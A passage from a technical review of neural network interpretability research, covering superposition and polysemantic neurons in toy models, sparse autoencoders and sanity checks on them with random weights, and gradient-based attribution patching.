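Sharing a dimension between two equally important features helps only if each is on in less than half of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, both must be on in fewer than 1 in 11 inputs, because sharing risks interference with the more important feature for a smaller benefit. The trained networks showed similar boundaries. As the researchers varied importance and sparsity, the second feature switched abruptly between having no representation, sharing the dimension and taking it over. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also found more superposition with sparser inputs. In its simplified model, the most important features can each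 get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three equally important features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two is −1/2, so an active feature gives each of the others a reading of −1/2. With $b = 0$, the network reconstructs its input as follows:

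| Active features | Hidden layer $h$ | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The triangle recovers a single active feature exactly and two active features at half strength. Three active features cancel completely, so no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the triangle's expected loss is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, compared with $p$ for keeping two features and dropping the third. At $p = 0.01$, the triangle's loss is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01. At $p = 0.5$, the triangle is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5.

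The hidden layer in this example has no nonlinear function, so rotating all three directions together does not change any reconstruction. A rotation by 90 degrees changes $w_1$ to (0, 1), and the first coordinate of $h$, which had responded to all three features, no longer responds to the first feature. In this respect the model is more like the residual stream than the neurons of an MLP layer. Researchers still disagreed in November 2026 about where in a transformer superposition occurs.

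### Toy models with neurons

The same study therefore included separate experiments in which the hidden layer had a ReLU, so that its axes were neurons. One network had five neurons for ten features of decreasing importance. At each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stood for one feature. When they were active between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, three neurons still stood for one feature each, and the other two together encoded three more. At 5 to 8 per cent, all five neurons were polysemantic and together encoded eight features. At 4 per cent or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

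The researchers acknowledge that this network does not need the ReLU in the middle to copy a list of numbers, so training bypasses it, for example by keeping the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore set a task that does need the ReLU, which was to compute the absolute value of features that could now be negative. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features without sharing, and the researchers gave the network 100.

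Each neuron had one meaning when features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, and every neuron was highly polysemantic when features were active 0.1 per cent of the time. At frequencies in between, both kinds existed, and the most important features tended to have neurons of their own. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most excite such a neuron would see just the main feature and conclude that the neuron had one meaning, so premise N2 fails here too.

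The weights also show how two features can share a neuron during a computation. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and feeds A's output with weight 1/2 and B's output with weight 2. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is 1/2. B's output is then 1, which is correct, and A's output is wrong by only 1/4. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2. A's output is then 1, which is correct, but B's is 4 when it should be 0. The trained network had a second neuron that strongly lowered B's output in this case, and the final ReLU turned the negative result into zero. Neither neuron's contribution can be understood without the other's, which is a difficulty for premise N3.

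Later toy experiments show that having more sparse features than neurons is not always enough to make training share neurons for a computation, and that the loss also matters. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the network's design had mixed the features together in the task itself, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed task. With squared errors, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large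 errors more heavily, it handled all the features, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 features.

### From polysemantic neurons to the wrong unit

The case against reading neurons one at a time usually runs as follows:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
2. They do so because the layer represents more features than it has neurons.
3. If there are more features than neurons, no set of axes can give every feature its own axis.
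4. The units of an explanation should each correspond to one feature.

Neurons are therefore the wrong units to study, and researchers should instead look for the feature directions, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

Premise 3 is simple counting. Premise 4 is reasonable for describing what a layer represents, but less so for describing how it computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a full account of the computation must include that step. The conclusion is also broader than the toy results, in which some neurons had a single feature while others in the same layer had several. But neurons could be the wrong units even if premise 2 were false, since they are poor units in the rotated example, where nothing is in superposition. If premise 2 is true, a better set of axes would not help, and researchers need more directions than there are neurons.

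The evidence for premise 2 in real networks is mostly indirect. The toy model predicts more sharing among rarer features. "Toy Models of Superposition" notes that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, whose features are presumably rarer, since floppy ears appear in fewer places in a picture than edges do. It also reports that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic. If that layer distinguishes the German "die" from the English one, its features would be very rare too. Both observations fit the prediction, but the fit depends on guesses about how often the features occur.

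Gurnee and colleagues detected "social security" by adding up the activations of three neurons, which shows that a feature can be spread over several neurons. But features could also be spread out this way without superposition, if they were rotated relative to the neurons. Demonstrating superposition directly would require recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

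### Sharing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A network starts with random weights, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. Training then strengthens both matches.

They studied this in a variant of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features. An added penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushed each feature towards a single neuron. Any two of the $n$ features have a 1 in $m$ chance of starting out with the same best neuron, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which makes about $n^2/2m$ collisions. In half of them, the two features push the neuron in the same direction and interfere until one loses its place. In the other half, one feature makes the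 neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output can tell these apart, so nothing separates them, and the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations over this range agreed fairly well with the formula.

The numbers may not hold for real networks. Every training input contained exactly one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If dogs and airplanes sometimes appeared together, training would favor separating them, though unrelated features rarely coincide in real data. This kind of sharing also needs negative activations, which a ReLU on the neuron itself would remove. The experiment shows that accidental sharing is possible, but not that it is common in the MLP layers of language models.

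Superposition and accidental sharing both predict that widening a layer will make its neurons less polysemantic. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that toy networks with more neurons per layer were more monosemantic, though they needed more computation, and this result fits either explanation. The two differ in how polysemanticity declines as the layer widens. Superposition is no longer necessary once there are as many neurons as features, whereas accidental sharing declines gradually and would still affect a quarter of the neurons at that point. Nobody can locate that point in a real model without knowing how many features the model has.

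Work by Kong and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that crowding can matter. Kong and colleagues split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when each original neuron represented many features. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, accidental sharing does not hurt performance, so removing it should not have improved accuracy.

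### Concepts that the observer draws too narrowly

Premise 1 depends on someone's judgement that two things are unrelated. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, mention a neuron that responds both to the sign outside a grocery store and to the rows of groceries inside. The pictures have little in common, but anyone who knows the word "grocery" will accept them as one concept. Sometimes the observer lacks the right word. A researcher who had never heard of entropy might notice that a neuron tracking it activates more when a gas gets hotter and also when two gases mix. The neuron would seem polysemantic even though it measures a single quantity.

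A neuron in a language model might activate on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money. It would seem to represent two unrelated concepts, but it may simply respond to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of polysemanticity had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form, and proposes a measure of this confound for individual MLP neurons.

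One can always suppose that a neuron has some hidden theme, so a proposed theme should be tested by whether it predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron. Olah and colleagues had rejected the idea that unit 4e:55 responds to a shape shared by cats and cars, based on the synthesized images. Elhage and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they consider it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features.

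### Features that share a function

A neuron may also combine two features because the computation requires it. Suppose that a layer has to multiply two numbers. It cannot do so directly, but it can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

by building approximations of the two squares out of ReLUs. For $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ the terms are 16 and 1, and their difference is 15. Some of the neurons involved respond to $x + y$, so they activate when either number is large. A researcher who varied one number at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet there are only two features, so the layer has no shortage of dimensions, and giving each neuron just one of the numbers would make the multiplication impossible.

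Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for a related phenomenon, in which a neuron responds to combinations of conditions. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, showed that nonlinear mixing makes it easier for a simple readout to classify those combinations. For example, a task might require a readout of 1 when exactly one of A and B is present, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a pure A neuron and a pure B neuron can do this, but with a third neuron C that activates only when both are present, the sum A + B − 2C works. C responds to two unrelated conditions together because the task depends on both.

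A neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars is unlike either example, and it is hard to think of a computation that would need to combine those two. Shared functions probably explain some apparently polysemantic neurons, but not the most striking ones. One way to look for a shared function in a language model is to check what the neuron contributes to the output. For example, a neuron that responds to two different kinds of text may have only one function if both kinds should be followed by a capital letter.

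### An attempt to train the problem away

If superposition is the cause, one remedy is to build a network in which sharing neurons does not pay. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations achieves this, but the loss goes up. Elhage and colleagues tried a different method on transformer language models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

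$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax's outputs add up to 1, and the largest inputs get by far the largest shares, so SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of its strength.

Neurons in the SoLU models seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. One would expect this if the models had relied on superposition, but the result is not decisive, because SoLU also makes neurons suppress one another, which could harm a model that needs many active neurons for reasons other than superposition.

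Adding a layer normalization after SoLU restored the lost performance. Each model then did about as well as an ordinary model within 5 per cent of its size. But layer normalization also undoes part of what SoLU does. SoLU reduces (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and layer normalization turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give if the two active entries were ten times as large. Features spread across several neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as small activations, which layer normalization then enlarges.

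Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret by examining 60 neurons from each model without knowing which models used it. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The interpretable share rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so part of the gain did not come from SoLU.

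The team also found kinds of neurons that they had been unable to find in ordinary models, including three early ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But they read the activations before the extra normalization, while the rest of the model receives them after it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After the normalization, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with these words. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the suspicion that some features were hidden in small activations. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the output of SoLU could think they understood all the features when many were invisible.

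They later became more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron's strongest activations can show that it has one meaning when highly active, but further experiments suggested that they are a poor guide to its weaker activations once researchers design networks to do well on the measure.

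## Learned features in place of neurons

Researchers who accepted the superposition explanation needed to find more directions than a layer has neurons. Since 2023 they have mostly looked for them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers who adopted SAEs stopped using neurons as the unit of study but kept much of the neuron assumption. They still expected to find units with one meaning each (premise N1) and still named each unit mainly from the inputs that activate it most (premise N2).

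### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list $f$, and a decoder, which turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one learned feature. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is a direction of length 1, and the decoder adds it to the reconstruction in proportion to $f_i$. The vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants that training adjusts along with the two matrices. Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

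$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose two neurons often activate together, at (1, 1). A dictionary with one item per neuron reconstructs this exactly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary that contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single activation of 1.41, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours items that match frequent combinations of neurons. The penalty also shrinks activations. If a single item points exactly along an activation of size $a$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an activation of 1 shrinks to 0.9, and any activation below 0.1 becomes 0. Another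 design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

There are two reasons to expect the learned features to satisfy N1 where neurons did not. The dictionary can have many more items than the layer has neurons, so features do not have to share an item for lack of room. Only a few items can be active at once, so each has to account for a large part of the activation by itself.

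Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to train the language model itself to have sparse activations. Neurons remained polysemantic even in models where only one could activate at a time. The researchers explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. If the neuron activates only in A, the model can predict the next token with certainty there, but three tokens are equally likely in the other contexts, so the average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it activates in both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every context and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.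 An SAE minimises squared errors instead, and that loss need not create the same preference.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-block transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. They then trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They set aside 168 features that never activated in a large sample and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million.

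One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 25 per cent where the feature was barely active and 98 per cent where it was strongly active. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, so the label describes what the feature does as well as what activates it, as premise N3 requires. No single neuron matched the feature, and the one with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers chose this feature and a few others for being easy to test, so they also needed a fairer sample.

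One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons blind, using examples from the whole range of each unit's activations, not just the top ones. The scale ran to 14 and covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating tokens and the tokens the unit promoted. The median score was 12 for ranges of feature activation and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not even form a hypothesis. The gap is too large to be a matter of taste, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and one very small model. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used each unit's explanation to guess which tokens the unit promotes. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance is 50 per cent.

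The features also left part of the layer unexplained. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit its MLP layer provides. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports a greater loss in a larger model. With an SAE of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

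### Features that depend on the dictionary

The concepts that an SAE finds depend on how many features it has, whereas N1 suggests a fixed list with one concept per unit. In an SAE with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In an SAE with 4,096, they found three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that encode ordinary text. Larger SAEs split the concept further, and one had over a hundred features that responded primarily to the word "the" in different contexts. Each feature may have a single meaning, but nobody knows which size of SAE gives the right set of features.

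Sparsity can also distort what a feature means. In a problem called feature absorption, a feature for words that begin with "e" does not activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant feature covers that word and using one feature is sparser than using two. The label "begins with e" would then be wrong, and a reader could not tell from the top examples. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one.

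Still, the features are not arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different starting weights and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation between matching features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matching neurons.

### Observers compare neurons and dictionaries in image networks

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people to compare neurons with dictionary items in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They built the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorization, which also writes activations as sums of dictionary items but allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, decomposed the whole layer's activations on these images into ten dictionary items, and picked the item that was most often the strongest.

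Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. After an initial experiment, Colin and colleagues matched the subject matter of the two groups of images as closely as they could, to stop people from succeeding by subject matter alone. They think this only partly solved the problem.

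| Network | Subjects matched | Neurons, correct | Dictionary items, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Chance is 50 per cent. The dictionary's advantage nearly doubled for ResNet50 once the subjects matched, and in both networks it was larger in deeper layers. The dictionary items also affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did. The experiment provides much broader human evidence than a single rater can. It shows that some mixtures of neurons are easier to recognise than single neurons, but ten directions are far too few to show that these layers hold more features than neurons. The experiment also assumes N2, since people saw only strongly activating images as examples of each unit.

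### Transformers with random weights

An SAE is a trained network, and it might find readable features in almost anything. Researchers therefore adapted the randomization tests used on heatmaps. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone provides.

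Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on larger models. They trained TopK SAEs, with 32 active features per token, on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. The first had the original weights from before training, the second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third also had new random weights but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

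To score the features, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and predicted from the explanation whether the feature activated on those tokens. In the smallest models, features from random transformers scored relatively low. The gap between trained and random transformers narrowed as model size increased, and their results overlapped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random transformers.

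One measure did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that activates only on "tasks" has $H = 0$, and one that spreads evenly over eight tokens has $H = 3$. In the trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, as would be expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models it was lower and did not rise. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, because the noise control had it too. The trained model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and a good explanation. One such candidate from a middle layer responded to several words in texts about economic development, whereas the examples from random models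 mostly responded to one word, such as "papers" or "small".

### How random weights yield readable features

The features of a random transformer are readable because the text already has structure, and random weights do not remove it. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of properties, few of them present at once, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

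$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ has not. If "papers" enters as (1, 0) and "tasks" as (0, 1), the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns them into (1, 2) and (−1, 1). An SAE can learn these two directions as easily as the original ones, and "activates on the word papers" is then a correct explanation of the first. In the control, "papers" enters as a different vector each time, so there is no direction to learn.

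Nonlinear layers make this account less exact, but random ones may even make data easier for SAEs to describe. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks and found that SAEs could often describe the outputs with less activity than the inputs, at the same accuracy. Even unstructured noise looked fairly sparse after passing through a random network. They leave open whether preserving the structure of text or adding sparsity matters more in transformers.

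An SAE on a random transformer therefore describes real regularities, but they come from the text, much as the outlines in some heatmaps come from the picture. The lesson also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained transformers than from random ones on chess games, where useful concepts need not be rare.

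### Random dictionaries on trained transformers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions are random, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
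- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that trigger each feature are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature, and chance is 0.5. For causal editing, they swap feature activations between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to change one fact about the city and leave the others alone. The score averages success at both. The results for layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features per token, were as follows:

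| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches on all three. The trained SAE was significantly better at explained variance in all 30 comparisons across layers, models and SAE designs, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of a tie.

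The causal editing score is a poor test because an edit that does nothing leaves every other fact intact and so should already score about 0.5. In Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that probing has a different weakness, because some of the 73,728 features will track a concept by chance.

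For automated explanations, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. The small gap is not very surprising, because the score depends only on when a feature activates, and the encoder, which determines this, was free to learn. The directions were also not really random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced that 0.6 to about 0.3, and the scores for probing and causal editing fell only slightly, to 0.637 and 0.681.

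The frozen encoder is the stricter test of readability because its features' triggers are not learned. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. That some did is consistent with what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the top sentences for random directions usually share a pattern. Here the structure comes from the trained model as well as the text.

Explained variance, the one measure that always separated trained from random, does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 synthetic features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost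 all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly every one and the other three almost none. The synthetic features occurred independently of one another, unlike those of real text, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true features.

### The scores or the features

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests discredit the scores more than the features. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the random-transformer results but attributed them partly to the automated explanation pipeline. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that such scores mix up how interpretable a feature is with how good its explanation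 is. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and advises against using two of its measures.

The critics largely agree with this reply. Heap and colleagues write that their result does not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call theirs a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The reply is correct on this narrow point, because a random network passing a test is not evidence against a trained network that also passes. But accepting it means giving up automated scores, which were the main evidence that N1 holds for thousands of features at a time. Without them, the case for N1 depends on smaller studies that also checked what features do to the output.

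*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) offers a better way to score SAEs, by matching their features to concepts that people had labelled in two sets of images. The scores dropped clearly when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs, while one existing measure hardly changed on either set. This method can confirm only concepts that somebody thought to label, whereas one attraction of SAEs was that they could find unexpected ones.

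N2 persists in the scoring procedure. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the contexts that activate it most, then uses the description to sort 20 new examples, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. The test favours strongly active examples, so a description can score well while missing many of the neuron's weaker activations. The same was true of the scores for GPT-2's neurons.

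## Gradient attribution applied to a model's internal parts

Backpropagation computes a derivative for every activation it passes on its way back to the input, so the methods behind heatmaps can also score a model's internal units. Dai and colleagues did this in 2021 by applying integrated gradients to BERT's neurons. Researchers have since used gradients to estimate how a specified change to an internal unit would affect the output. They can then make that change and measure the result, which may show that the estimate was wrong.

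### Swapping one activation

The direct method, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, overwrites a single activation with its value from the other, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect is the change in a chosen metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The model does much of the same processing for both prompts, such as recognising English and expecting a name, so the swap isolates the units that track who gave the bag.

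The direction of the swap matters when units can replace one another. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer. Copying one head's activation from the good run into the bad run restores the answer, but copying a bad activation into the good run changes nothing, because the other head is still enough to produce it. If the model needs both heads, the first swap doesn't restore the answer and the second one breaks it.

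Each swap requires a separate run of the model. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a 1,024-token prompt.

### Change in activation times gradient

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate. If $a$ is a unit's activation on the prompt being run, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $m$ the metric, then

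$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken at $a$. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass provide the estimates for all units at once. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times. When $a'$ is zero, the formula is gradient times input with the sign reversed and the activation in place of the input.

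Suppose that the metric is $v^2$ and the swap changes $v$ from 1 to 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope of $v^2$ is $2v$, so the gradient at 1 predicts 2 × 2 = 4. The gradient at 3 predicts 6 × 2 = 12. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path:

$$(3 - 1) \int_0^1 2(1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \times 4 = 8$$

For a single smooth function of one number, averaging the gradient along the path is always exact. In practice a sum replaces the integral. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses ten points, starting at the patched value and stopping one step short of the original, which would give 8.4 here. The extra accuracy takes more computation, because each point needs its own gradient and units in successive layers need separate runs.

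All these methods estimate the number 8, which anyone can measure by running the model with the swap, so a single run is enough to show that an estimate from attribution patching is wrong. Heatmap scores can't be checked this way, because the correct share for a token depends on the baseline and on the rule for dividing the output. People have often judged heatmaps by whether the bright parts look sensible.

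Kramár and colleagues therefore rank the units by estimated effect and then actually patch them in that order, a step they call verification. This exposes false alarms but misses important units whose estimates were wrongly close to zero, because the researcher never gets that far down the list. Nanda likewise presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests.

The result of this check also depends on how the activation patching is done. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus on the method, including which metric to use and how to alter the prompt. A verified effect shows that a unit matters for the difference between two particular prompts, but not what the unit represents or what it does on other texts.

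### Effects that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important units, the first of which is saturation in attention. Suppose a query can attend to two keys, and its score for the first is 5 higher than for the second. After the softmax, the first key has a weight of 0.993, and the slope there is only about 0.0066. If patching that key reduces the difference to 0, its weight falls by 0.49, but the gradient gives an estimate of only 0.03. They fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

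The other reason is cancellation. A unit can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, so the unit ranks much lower than it should.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average. The average may overstate the unit's importance, but verification will correct that.

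The method with both repairs is called AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important units with less compute than the gradient-free alternatives, and the repairs helped further. For neurons averaged over many prompts, however, Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain version, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They also patch random subsets of the unverified units to put an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect they might have missed. This assumes that the effects of the units roughly add up.

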